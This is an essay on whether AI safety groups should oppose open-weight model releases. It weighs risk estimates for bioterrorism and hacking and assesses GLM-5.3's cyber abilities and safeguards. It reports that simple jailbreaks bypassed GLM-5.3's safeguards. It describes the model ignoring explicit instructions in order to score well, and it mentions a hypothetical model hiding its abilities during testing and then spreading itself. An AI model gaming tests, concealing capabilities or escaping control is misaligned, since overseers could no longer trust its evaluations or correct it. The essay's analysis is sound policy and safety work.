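The dates don't fit a simple account in which a new view of the main danger caused the softening. Forethought published its work on coups three months after the consensus on marginal risk had formed, so that work can't have started it. Alexander writes that from about 2023 the community put more effort into a global pause, which would have constrained the leading companies first. But opposition to open weights was then at its height, so people evidently worried about the leading companies and open weights at the same time.

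This explanation accounts better for who softened. If it is right, biosecurity specialists should have been the last to relax about open weights, and some prominent ones never did.

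## Is it a sound strategy not to campaign against open weights?

Ryan Greenblatt and Scott Alexander have given the fullest explanations of why someone who fears AI might choose not to campaign against open weights. Both expect open models to do real harm. Greenblatt thinks the models' help against a larger danger probably outweighs that harm. Alexander thinks the harm will push governments to act even without the safety community's help.

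### Greenblatt's argument

Greenblatt, who works at the safety organisation Redwood Research, published *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* in June 2025, just after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards. He thought other companies probably had, or would soon have, models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, and he asked whether people should oppose publishing the weights of such models.

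He worries most about AI that can do all human intellectual work and might take over. He puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30%, and expects takeover and other AI dangers to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average across possible outcomes.

He estimates that open models at the amateur-weapons level would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year, in expectation, than if only closed models had the ability and their safeguards worked well. Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, he puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and he doubts that open weights bring economic benefits that large. He would therefore consider the releases harmful unless they had some further benefit.

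The further benefit is a lower risk of takeover. Open weights let people outside the companies do safety research, and they show the public what AI can do, which might also make it harder for a few people to use AI to seize power. Greenblatt thinks this benefit probably outweighs the deaths. But he describes releasing the models as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, and he won't campaign for their release.

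He also doesn't want people who worry mainly about takeover to campaign against open weights. They would be fighting something that probably helps them, and they would antagonise the many people who like open models. He counts writing op-eds, lobbying, organising company employees and running social media campaigns as advocacy, but not simply saying that a release is bad.

### How the numbers work

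Greenblatt starts from COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people, and guesses that open models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like it by "somewhat more than 0.1%". At exactly 0.1%, the expected toll is

0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 deaths a year.

That is less than a third of his headline figure. To reach 100,000, the added chance would have to be about 0.33%, or the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people. He allows for both, stressing that a few extreme outcomes could account for much of the harm and that one well-publicised attack might inspire others, as mass shootings do.

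Greenblatt's guess of 100,000 deaths doesn't look absurd next to the historical toll of epidemics, though the comparison doesn't settle whether it is right. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, calculated that epidemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023. At that rate, 2.36 million people a year would die today, so Greenblatt's figure would add about 4%. Grilo had little idea whether this was too high or too low. Greenblatt replied that more formal estimates existed but were not yet public.

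The following month, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported a survey of 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters on the yearly risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Closed weights, safeguards against jailbreaking and compulsory screening of DNA orders would together lower it to 0.4%.

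The whole package therefore removes 0.85 percentage points of risk. That would save an expected 850 lives a year if each epidemic killed the minimum of 100,000, and 255,000 if each killed 30 million. Greenblatt's figure falls inside this wide range. But closed weights would account for only part of the saving, and he thinks better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level.

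The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak after seeing the results of the 2025 laboratory trial with novices.

However, the exact death toll hardly affects Greenblatt's conclusion. There are about 8 billion people, so

100,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0000125, or 0.00125%.

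A year of these deaths is equivalent to a rise of 0.00125 percentage points (one in 80,000) in the chance that everyone dies. If a year of open releases lowers that chance by more than this, it prevents more expected deaths than it causes, even counting only people alive today. If open models caused a million deaths a year, the break-even point would still be 0.0125 percentage points.

Nobody can measure an effect that small. Greenblatt's 30% could easily be wrong by 10 percentage points, which is 8,000 times the break-even amount. His conclusion therefore depends on whether open weights make extinction slightly more or slightly less likely, and he says he hasn't fully justified his answer.

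There are plausible arguments on both sides. Outside researchers might find a flaw that the companies missed, and open models do help research, though most of that value comes from small ones. But Greenblatt accepts that other outsiders would use the weights to make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad. A commenter on his post said that North Korea probably couldn't build a leading model but might be able to fine-tune one. Another commenter feared that a model could hide its abilities during its developer's tests, get published, and then spread by itself. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* calls it doubtful that such a model would gain much power that way, and describes AI systems that influential institutions have chosen to use as a greater worry.

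Even the effect of open weights on the pace of AI progress is unclear. In the LessWrong discussion *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad*, one participant thought that publishing Llama and Grok had small indirect effects, for example by increasing hype and investment, but wasn't sure whether these sped progress up or slowed it down.

### When restraint makes sense

The expected deaths from bioterrorism are a reason to oppose the releases, even for someone who can't tell whether open weights raise or lower the risk of takeover. Whether to campaign then depends on what else the effort could achieve. On Greenblatt's estimate, a campaign with a 1% chance of keeping all such models closed for a year would save 1,000 lives in expectation, an excellent result for a small organisation. The same effort spent on preventing takeover would save as many if it lowered the chance that everyone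 dies by one in 8 million.

People who work on AI takeover may reasonably believe they can do better than that. Greenblatt wrote his advice for them, and it gives a biosecurity group no reason to keep quiet. To save that many lives, the campaign would also have to keep all such models closed, including Chinese ones.

Greenblatt also supports measures that don't require a fight over openness. Developers could remove virology from the training data, which he guesses might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, and governments could require better screening of DNA orders. He thinks it would be unacceptable for a company to publish these models without testing them seriously for biological risks.

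His tolerance has limits. He thinks publication would probably become harmful once models could do either of two things:

- speed up AI research significantly, perhaps making progress in algorithms 1.5 times as fast;
- replicate and adapt autonomously, which means keeping copies of themselves running and getting what they need without human help.

He also thinks publication would be harmful once models could significantly speed up research into new biological weapons, though he is less sure of this. He objects to releases that reveal important training methods rivals don't already know. But he might come to favour publishing very capable models if researchers largely solved AI misalignment.

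Even above these limits, he isn't convinced that a campaign would be worthwhile, because he thinks large companies and governments probably won't want to publish models that capable. He admits, though, that a company might underestimate its own model or have a commercial reason to release it.

### Alexander's argument

In August 2026 Alexander argued more generally in Astral Codex Ten that people should press for early action only when the first small disaster, or "foreshock", would come too late. He thinks the public hates preparing for disasters but loves reacting to them, and cites 9/11, COVID-19 and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. In his view, asking for sacrifices beforehand wastes political capital, but the same request becomes popular after a foreshock.

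By this rule he would campaign about AI takeover. A superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning, so there might be no smaller disaster first to warn people. Alignment research could also take years. Chinese military AI might also give the public little warning. Anthropic argued in its July statement that the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret for its army. Both dangers could arise even if nobody published weights.

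Hacking is different because its victims notice it. Alexander expects that unless defenders using AI keep up, open models will cause billions of dollars of damage, and governments will panic and ban them. Either way, he sees no chance that officials will do nothing while the internet collapses.

He makes a similar argument about bioterrorism. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. An anthrax attack might then kill two people instead of one, and he expects that to be enough for a ban.

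Finally, Alexander thinks a fight now would use up all of the safety community's political capital and still fail. The supporters of open weights are numerous and sure they are right. He also thinks they have a point about freedom, and that the safety community owes them a chance to show that open models can be safe enough.

### Will there be a small disaster first?

The median death toll is a poor guide because a single pandemic could kill more people than every other biological attack combined. Greenblatt's estimate depends almost entirely on such rare events. Alexander concedes the best version of this objection, which is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody may attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase.

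A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If attacks happen at random at an average rate of r a year, the chance of none in T years is

e^(−rT).

RAND's researchers counted 36 biological attacks in 50 years, or 0.72 a year. At that rate, if AI took a year to go from doubling an attacker's effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand, there would be a 49% chance of no attack in that year. Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. If it tripled their frequency, the chance of no attack would fall to about 12%. But not every attacker would use AI, investigators might not find out when one did, and an attack that killed nobody might not alarm anyone. Alexander also argues that even without a biological attack, hacking alone will get people's attention. That would help with biology only if governments responded with rules that covered both.

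It's also uncertain whether governments would respond. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries over eight years and found that those with more frequent or more severe natural disasters generally didn't improve their policies for reducing disaster risk any more than others did. But nobody is to blame for a flood or an earthquake, and a frightened government would find a ban more tempting than long-term preparation. The study is therefore stronger evidence against the general claim that disasters bring reform than against Alexander's prediction about terrorism.

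The Hugging Face attack is a closer case, and people disagree about what it showed. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi agreed with Alexander that smaller disasters caused by misuse would probably come before any loss of control. But he took the muted reaction to the attack as a sign that governments might not act until something catastrophic happened. One bill that followed, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models on request. Open models can't have such a switch, and Zvi pointed out that the bill exempts them. Congress had little reason to cover open models, since closed ones had carried out the attack. A disaster that clearly involved an open model might bring the response Alexander expects.

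Officials may restrict open weights even without a disaster. In *AI #176 Part 2*, Zvi quoted a July 2026 Reuters report that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to China's best models. Two months earlier, Chinese legal experts had discussed a scheme that would bar the most sensitive models from public release. If governments restrict open weights for their own security, safety groups have less need to use their political influence to campaign for restrictions. Neither China nor the United States had imposed such restrictions at the time.

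Alexander's plan is weakest on what happens after a ban. A ban would stop new releases, but criminals would keep the models they already had and could go on improving them. So the foreshock has to come while the best open models, even after retraining, are still far from able to cause a catastrophe. That seems likely for hacking, but it is a gamble for biology because, as Dario Amodei argued, attackers might need much less time than vaccine developers.

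### Would early opposition set a precedent?

Another objection is that opposing a fairly harmless release makes it easier to stop a dangerous one later. Greenblatt isn't persuaded because he doesn't want to start a big fight over a demand he only half believes in, for a small and doubtful gain. The fight over SB 1047 somewhat supports his view, since it turned open-source developers against the safety community and ended in a veto.

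But waiting also sets a precedent. Each year of open releases makes more businesses depend on them and leaves more companies ready to sign another letter like the one of July 2026. If the coalition for open weights is too strong to challenge in 2026, it may be even stronger when the models are more dangerous. Alexander is betting that a disaster would outweigh these effects.

An easier way to set a precedent is to ask developers to say now which abilities would make them stop publishing weights. Greenblatt would not want the limit set at helping amateurs make weapons, but he could consistently support one at the point where models significantly speed up AI research. He already favours holding companies to limits they have set themselves. Such a promise wouldn't bind companies that refused to make it, but it would burden open-source developers much less than a ban.

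### Does warning in advance earn credibility?

One commenter on Greenblatt's post wanted some people to call these releases a terrible idea beforehand, so that others would trust them after things went wrong. That is a good reason to make predictions, but they build trust only if they come true. Zvi wrote in July 2026 that some critics had called for limits far too early, on models that weren't very advanced. He said that many of the dangers they described had proved mostly harmless, and that the advocates of openness deserved credit for being right. He included himself among those who had expected serious harm sooner.

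Predicting rare disasters is an especially bad way to build a reputation. If open models add 0.33% to the yearly chance of a great pandemic, there is about a 97% chance that they will not have caused one within ten years. Someone who warned of it would probably look foolish even if the estimate was exactly right. Hacking is a better subject for a public forecast because people can check predictions such as Zvi's, that open models would probably match Claude Mythos's abilities within a year.

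Greenblatt and Alexander both allow people to make predictions without campaigning, so neither asks anyone to give up this benefit. The credibility objection therefore applies to people who say nothing.

### Does silence mislead the public?

The same is true of the objection about candour. If experts believe that publishing some models will kill people and don't say so, officials and voters may conclude that the experts see no problem. In July 2026 an official could have read the technology companies' letter supporting open weights but found no comparable letter from safety organisations opposing them.

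Alexander recommends the message "here is our honest prediction, but we take no action". He also says that if the community supports another policy that would hurt open weights, it should admit this. Greenblatt published his post partly to put his views on record. Malo Bourgon, who runs Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was similarly candid with Canadian MPs. According to openparliament.ca, he told them that releasing ever more powerful models openly could make the world unstable and impossible to control, but that developers should open-source every model that doesn't pose such risks.

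Greenblatt's advice about candour is less clear than it first appears. His definition of advocacy leaves people free to say that a release is bad, but he also lists statements he thinks people shouldn't make. One is that a company's release was very harmful on balance because it helped amateurs make weapons. He would rather they said that the company had broken its own safety policy, if it had. People who share his view of the benefits can follow this advice and still speak accurately. But someone who thinks the release did more harm than good would have to replace their real objection with a more convenient one, and listeners would learn less about their views.

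Silence may not even earn safety groups much goodwill, since they may be blamed anyway. Alexander reports that some supporters of open weights already suspect the safety community of leading the opposition, and he calls this a reasonable inference. Explaining their position would at least give critics something definite to check. Alexander's version of restraint, which includes the honest prediction, is therefore better than saying nothing.

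### What the two texts show about motive

Alexander and Greenblatt both state their strategy openly, but only Alexander's restraint is mainly strategic. Greenblatt holds back largely because he thinks the releases probably do more good than harm, and the political downside of campaigning is an additional reason. If he changed his mind about the benefits, he might still decide not to campaign, but his reason would then be mainly strategic.

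Greenblatt also wrote that he wanted to reduce the chance of "poorly targeted advocacy", so in June 2025 he evidently thought some people might otherwise campaign against open weights. Few did, but there is no evidence that his post was the reason.

Alexander didn't claim to know why most safety organisations had stayed neutral. An organisation might do so to save political capital, as he does, or because its staff disagree, a donor dislikes the subject, or no one has time to work on it. Those that had deliberately adopted his strategy should have published predictions about the harm they expected, and most of the quiet ones hadn't. Internal strategy papers or staff interviews could show whether they had rejected a campaign or never seriously considered one.

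## Does the evidence of 2026 justify the softer position?

The softer position can be right even if people adopted it for poor reasons. By late 2026 most of the safety community tolerated most open releases, wanted conditions on the most dangerous ones, and did not campaign for a law. GLM-5.3 was the hardest test of that position so far. The Chinese company Z.ai published its weights around the end of August, and on one hacking test it scored about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which in April Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release widely.

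### What testers found in GLM-5.3

Z.ai itself gave the first warning about its new model. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained the model on hacking tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws an attacker might use. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

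An attacker who has found a flaw still needs an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which gives a model a vulnerability and measures whether it can build a complete exploit. The testers also recorded which milestones each model reached. In July CAISI reported that Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2. On 17 September it published an assessment of GLM-5.3, which it called the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

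Anthropic published its own tests twelve days later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared the model with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts (12.2%), and Mythos Preview produced 56 (13.7%). The standard error of the difference is

√(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410) ≈ 0.023,

which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 3 percentage points in GLM-5.3's favour to 6 in Mythos Preview's. This treats every attempt as independent. If the testers made several attempts on each flaw, the real uncertainty is larger. The test therefore doesn't show that either model is better at building exploits.

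Other measures put GLM-5.3 further behind, as Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In Z.ai's own results, it scored 54.4% on exploits, compared with 78.0% for the newer Claude Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). These percentages can't be compared with Anthropic's counts because the testing conditions were different.

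The larger difference was in the safeguards. In Anthropic's simulated attacks, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and never got past Claude's. But as CAISI pointed out in its report on GLM-5.2, a determined attacker can get round an open model's safeguards however well they resist clever prompts, so GLM-5.3 would have been vulnerable even if it had resisted every technique Anthropic tried. Anthropic's figures mainly show that attackers without the skill to do this can still get past GLM-5.3's safeguards.

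Anthropic had a commercial interest in these findings. It sells a closed competitor to GLM-5.3, it was losing customers to cheap Chinese models, and a test in which Claude's safeguards hold and a rival's fail is good advertising. That is a reason to look for confirmation from people who don't sell models. There is plenty for the model's abilities, including from CAISI, a government body. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing exploits as GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Anthropic is the only source for the exact rate at which GLM-5.3's safeguards failed.

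Irregular, a security company, ran a test closer to a real attack. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which GLM-5.3 had to choose a route into a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from mistakes. It completed three of them at least once and refused none. Irregular had never recorded a better result for an open model, though *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Completing a scenario at least once shows that an attack is possible, but not that an attacker could rely on the model to carry it out.

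Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had reconstructed code from memory, which helped it find the answer. Closed models did the same. A model that remembers the original program can spot the change, which is much easier than finding a flaw nobody has noticed. Cutting off the internet doesn't prevent this, because the memory is in the weights. This casts doubt on tests of finding flaws in well-known code, but much less on the network scenarios, where the model had to break into the network and bring back data.

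By December the argument over whether GLM-5.3 equalled Mythos Preview mattered less. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's new model, whose weights came out in November, had matched Mythos 5, the best closed model of June, on three simulated networks with stronger defences than before. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. The lag between open and closed models had stayed about the same since July, but the models anyone could download had become considerably better at hacking.

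### What a month or two of silence can show

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and so has a stake in the debate, answered the warnings in October 2026 with a post titled *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. He pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, and asked why not if the model was as dangerous as Anthropic said.

It's a fair question, because people who warn of a danger should be willing to say what they expect to see. How much the silence tells us depends on how many attacks there would be and how often the public would learn which model the attackers had used. Suppose people using GLM-5.3 carry out r serious attacks a month, and investigators publicly link a fraction p of them to the model within the period. The chance of hearing about none in T months is

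e^(−r × p × T).

If there is one attack a month and each has a one-in-ten chance of being attributed, the chance of seeing no attributed attack in six weeks is e^(−0.15), or 86%. Someone who thought the model was equally likely to be causing attacks at this rate or causing none should lower the probability of attacks only from 50% to 46%. At 20 attacks a month, the chance of seeing no attributed attack would be only 5%. Lambert's observation is therefore decent evidence against frequent attacks but very weak evidence against occasional ones.

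The chance of attribution is a guess, but there are good reasons to think it's low. Saxe's main worry in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* is that criminals can run an open model with nobody watching. Saxe cites two cases of hackers using Claude to automate much of their work, including a large espionage campaign. We know about both because Anthropic could see what its customers were doing and published reports. If the same hackers had run GLM-5.3 on their own computers, the only record of the model's role might have been on those computers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that American businesses already use Chinese open models widely and that much of this use, though legitimate, is hard to track.

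Attackers also need time to get a very large model running, build tools around it and choose a target, and investigators may then take months to work out what happened. By early December nobody appears to have publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3, which extends the period without a public attribution to about three months. On the same assumptions, the estimate falls from 46% to 43%.

Attack trends could provide better evidence because measuring them doesn't require identifying which model attackers used. If open models were helping attackers much, criminals should start exploiting newly announced flaws sooner, and the number of victims should rise above its earlier trend. Closed models might still be responsible for some of the increase. An altered copy of GLM-5.3 found on a seized criminal server would be stronger evidence than these trends.

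Lambert's point counts against the people who sounded most certain. Saxe had called GLM-5.2 an emergency. It had been available since June, and Kimi K3 followed in July. Anyone who expected either model to cause swift and obvious disaster was wrong and should admit it.

### What defenders gained

The best example of an open model helping a victim is still Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 in July, after a closed model had refused to help. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 found that the model's safeguards would let it assist with building exploits. CAISI counted this laxity against the model, but much the same quality made it useful to Hugging Face. Analysing an attack involves many of the same requests as preparing one, so a filter that reliably blocks attackers will sometimes block victims too.

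We can't tell how often this happens from one case, or from the totals that companies publish. Z.ai said GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Anthropic said the selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its restricted programme for Mythos Preview, had found more than 10,000 in critical software. Both companies were promoting their own models, and neither total shows how many of the flaws were serious or how many had been fixed. But Glasswing shows that defenders can benefit greatly from a powerful model without its developer publishing the weights.

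Glasswing can't help people outside it. A small company that wasn't selected gets no head start, and a selected one may still be refused help during an emergency. Open weights serve those defenders well, but they serve criminals equally well, and criminals need only one unfixed flaw. Fasano and colleagues accepted that GLM-5.3 could also benefit defenders, but still judged that its lax safeguards significantly increased what malicious people could do. Nobody has measured the two effects on the same scale, so confident statements about the balance in either direction are guesses.

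The national-security publication Lawfare argues for hardening defences because nobody can keep such models from bad actors. That seems right about models already in circulation. Police can also go after criminals' other equipment. In the latest round of Operation Endgame, an international campaign against malware, they took down 106 servers and domains, and Dutch police cleaned nearly 15,000 infected websites. But malware networks often come back. One that police disrupted in May 2024 had reappeared by October.

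### What could make a release safer

Z.ai did take precautions. It added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's activity, trained the model to reject malicious tasks, and gave selected security partners access two weeks before everyone else. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quoted a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI who believed this was the first time a Chinese company had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons.

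Most of those protections disappeared with the release, and anyone with the weights can train away the remaining refusals. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both require organisations to register to use their most capable hacking models.

Two weeks is also too short to be a useful adaptation buffer. Commey's formula, which allows for the chance that attackers find a substitute before the defenders are ready, gave a four-month head start a 50% chance of success. At the same illustrative rates, a two-week head start has about a 9% chance. Two weeks is still better than nothing, and a staged release can be worthwhile if the partners use the time to find and fix the flaws the model is best at exploiting.

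Filtering the training data lasts longer, because a model can't be made to repeat material it was never trained on. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the research behind the tenfold improvement Casper described in his talk. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. Before training, they ran a quick search for suspicious terms to find documents that might concern dangerous biology, then used a second program to check those more closely and remove the ones that did. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

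They then attacked their own models with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood this far better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after the models had learned it.

How strong is that, in practice? Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the attack needed roughly

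6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A modern AI processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish that computation in under nine hours, and renting one for that long would cost well under $100. So a small filtered model is protected by the data and knowledge an attack requires, not by the expense of computing. An attacker has to assemble a good collection of dangerous text and know enough to recognise it, and someone who can do that has less need of the model.

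The more serious limit is that filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them, because filtering removes knowledge but not the ability to understand it. A filtered model connected to a search tool may find what the developers removed. The experiments also used small models and written tests, so they can't show how a model a hundred times larger would behave, or whether filtering would have changed anything in a laboratory.

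Filtering training data would do little about hacking. A developer can remove most papers on pandemic viruses without hurting a model's ability to write software, but it can't remove knowledge of how software fails and still have a model that programs well. GLM-5.3's hacking ability also came partly from practice, which a document filter can't catch. Filtering has to happen before the main training, and GLM-5.3 shares its base model with GLM-5.2, so Z.ai could not have filtered GLM-5.3's data without training a new base model.

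| Measure | After someone downloads the weights | Against hacking | Against biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening and monitoring | Stops working | Useful only on the developer's servers | Useful only on the developer's servers |
| Training the model to refuse | Holder can remove it | Weak | Weak |
| Filtering training data | Survived heavy retraining in small models | Little use, since the skill overlaps with programming | Promising, except when the model can search |
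| Staged release | Ends | Gives time to fix flaws | Gives too little time for vaccines |

Tamper resistance is a realistic aim for some kinds of knowledge but mostly an unsolved problem for skills. This makes testing before release more important, because a developer that can't limit how people use a model should at least find out what they could do with it.

At a minimum, a developer should compare its model with what people could already use, a step that the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* found missing from most evaluations. It must also test the model an attacker would have, which means removing the safeguards, giving the model search and other tools, and trying to make it more dangerous by fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Irregular's results suggest that evaluators should also check whether a model follows instructions, not just whether its answers are right.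 Irregular's testers explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and got the right answers.

Testing a model before release helps only if the developer has already decided what result would stop the release. Z.ai published its scores and then released the weights.

### How small increases add up

Marginal increases in risk can compound as well as add up. If each release raises the expected harm from open models by 5%, the harm after n releases is

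(1.05)ⁿ

times what it was. Fifteen releases double it. When a powerful open model appears every few weeks, that is about a year's worth.

Harm can also grow faster than ability. An attack on a network might need ten steps in a row to succeed. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, the whole attack works 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the time. At 85% it works 20% of the time, at 90% 35%, and at 95% 60%. Three improvements of five percentage points, each of which would look small on a test of single steps, make the whole attack more than five times as likely to succeed. These numbers are only illustrative, because real attackers can retry a failed step, but the effect is a good reason to test whole attacks, as AISI and Irregular do.

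The open-weight releases of 2026 brought a large increase in hacking ability. In July AISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on simulated networks as a closed model from November 2025. Five months later Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June 2026. Open models had made about seven months of closed-model progress in five months, and that progress included the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. The lag between open and closed models changed little, so tracking it alone would have missed this increase.

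One remedy is for developers to compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the models people could download at the start of 2025, rather than with last month's release. The obvious objection is that this blames the latest developer for everyone else's models, since withholding a model protects nobody if an equally capable one is already on a million computers.

Both comparisons are right, but for different decisions. A company that wants to know what it would achieve by holding back should use the current baseline. A government deciding how much to spend on defences, or whether an agreement among developers is worth pursuing, should use the fixed one, because it needs to know the total effect. Much of the softer position relies on the first comparison, which can justify each release in a series even if nobody would have approved their combined effect.

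### Hacking

The decision not to campaign for a ban over hacking risks is justified for the open models of 2026. Hacking with these models would cause serious but mostly recoverable damage, defenders benefit from them too, closed models of similar ability already exist, and nobody has seen the wave of attacks that the gravest warnings implied. A ban would also be too late to stop the copies already in circulation.

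The evidence doesn't justify indifference, though. At least four groups outside Z.ai found that GLM-5.3 was unusually capable, and even ordinary users could get past its protections. Z.ai could still have published the model after giving defenders months, rather than two weeks, to prepare. Safety organisations could have said so publicly without calling for a law, but apart from Anthropic, hardly any did. The verdict should change if investigators find open models behind major attacks, or if an open model gets through networks with strong defences, such as the hardest one AISI has built.

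### Biology

The softer position is much harder to defend here. The laboratory trial with novices used closed models from mid-2025 and was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The best open models are now stronger than the ones it tested, and no public trial has yet measured what a novice can do in a laboratory with one of them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models in its comparison, and anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

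This shows that developers are publishing current models without knowing whether they would enable a pandemic. A mistake of that kind with hacking would probably cost money and come to light, but with biology it might kill millions of people, and defenders can't issue a patch. Developers should therefore have to show that a leading open model gives little biological help before they publish it, a burden of proof that 57% of surveyed experts strongly favoured in 2023. Filtering makes this requirement easier to meet than it was then, since it costs less than 1% as much as training and removes little that most customers want. A safety group that accepts open weights in general could press for this requirement without contradicting itself.

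### AI research and escape from control

Current open models have not been shown to greatly speed up AI research or to keep themselves running against people's wishes, so tolerating them is reasonable for now. But these abilities have had much less public testing than hacking has, and some of the evidence from hacking bears on them. A model that can get through a defended network without help has one of the skills it would need to spread to other people's computers. GLM-5.3 also broke explicit instructions when that got it to the right answer. This is far from trying to escape, but it is unwelcome in a model that nobody can recall.

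The arguments for openness are weakest for models that cross these lines. Waiting for a small disaster makes sense only if the first disaster is small, and a marginal-risk comparison doesn't help with the first model that poses a new kind of danger. If open models continue to trail closed ones by four to seven months, developers and governments will have about half a year between the first closed model with such abilities and the first open one. They need to agree on the limit before that closed model appears.
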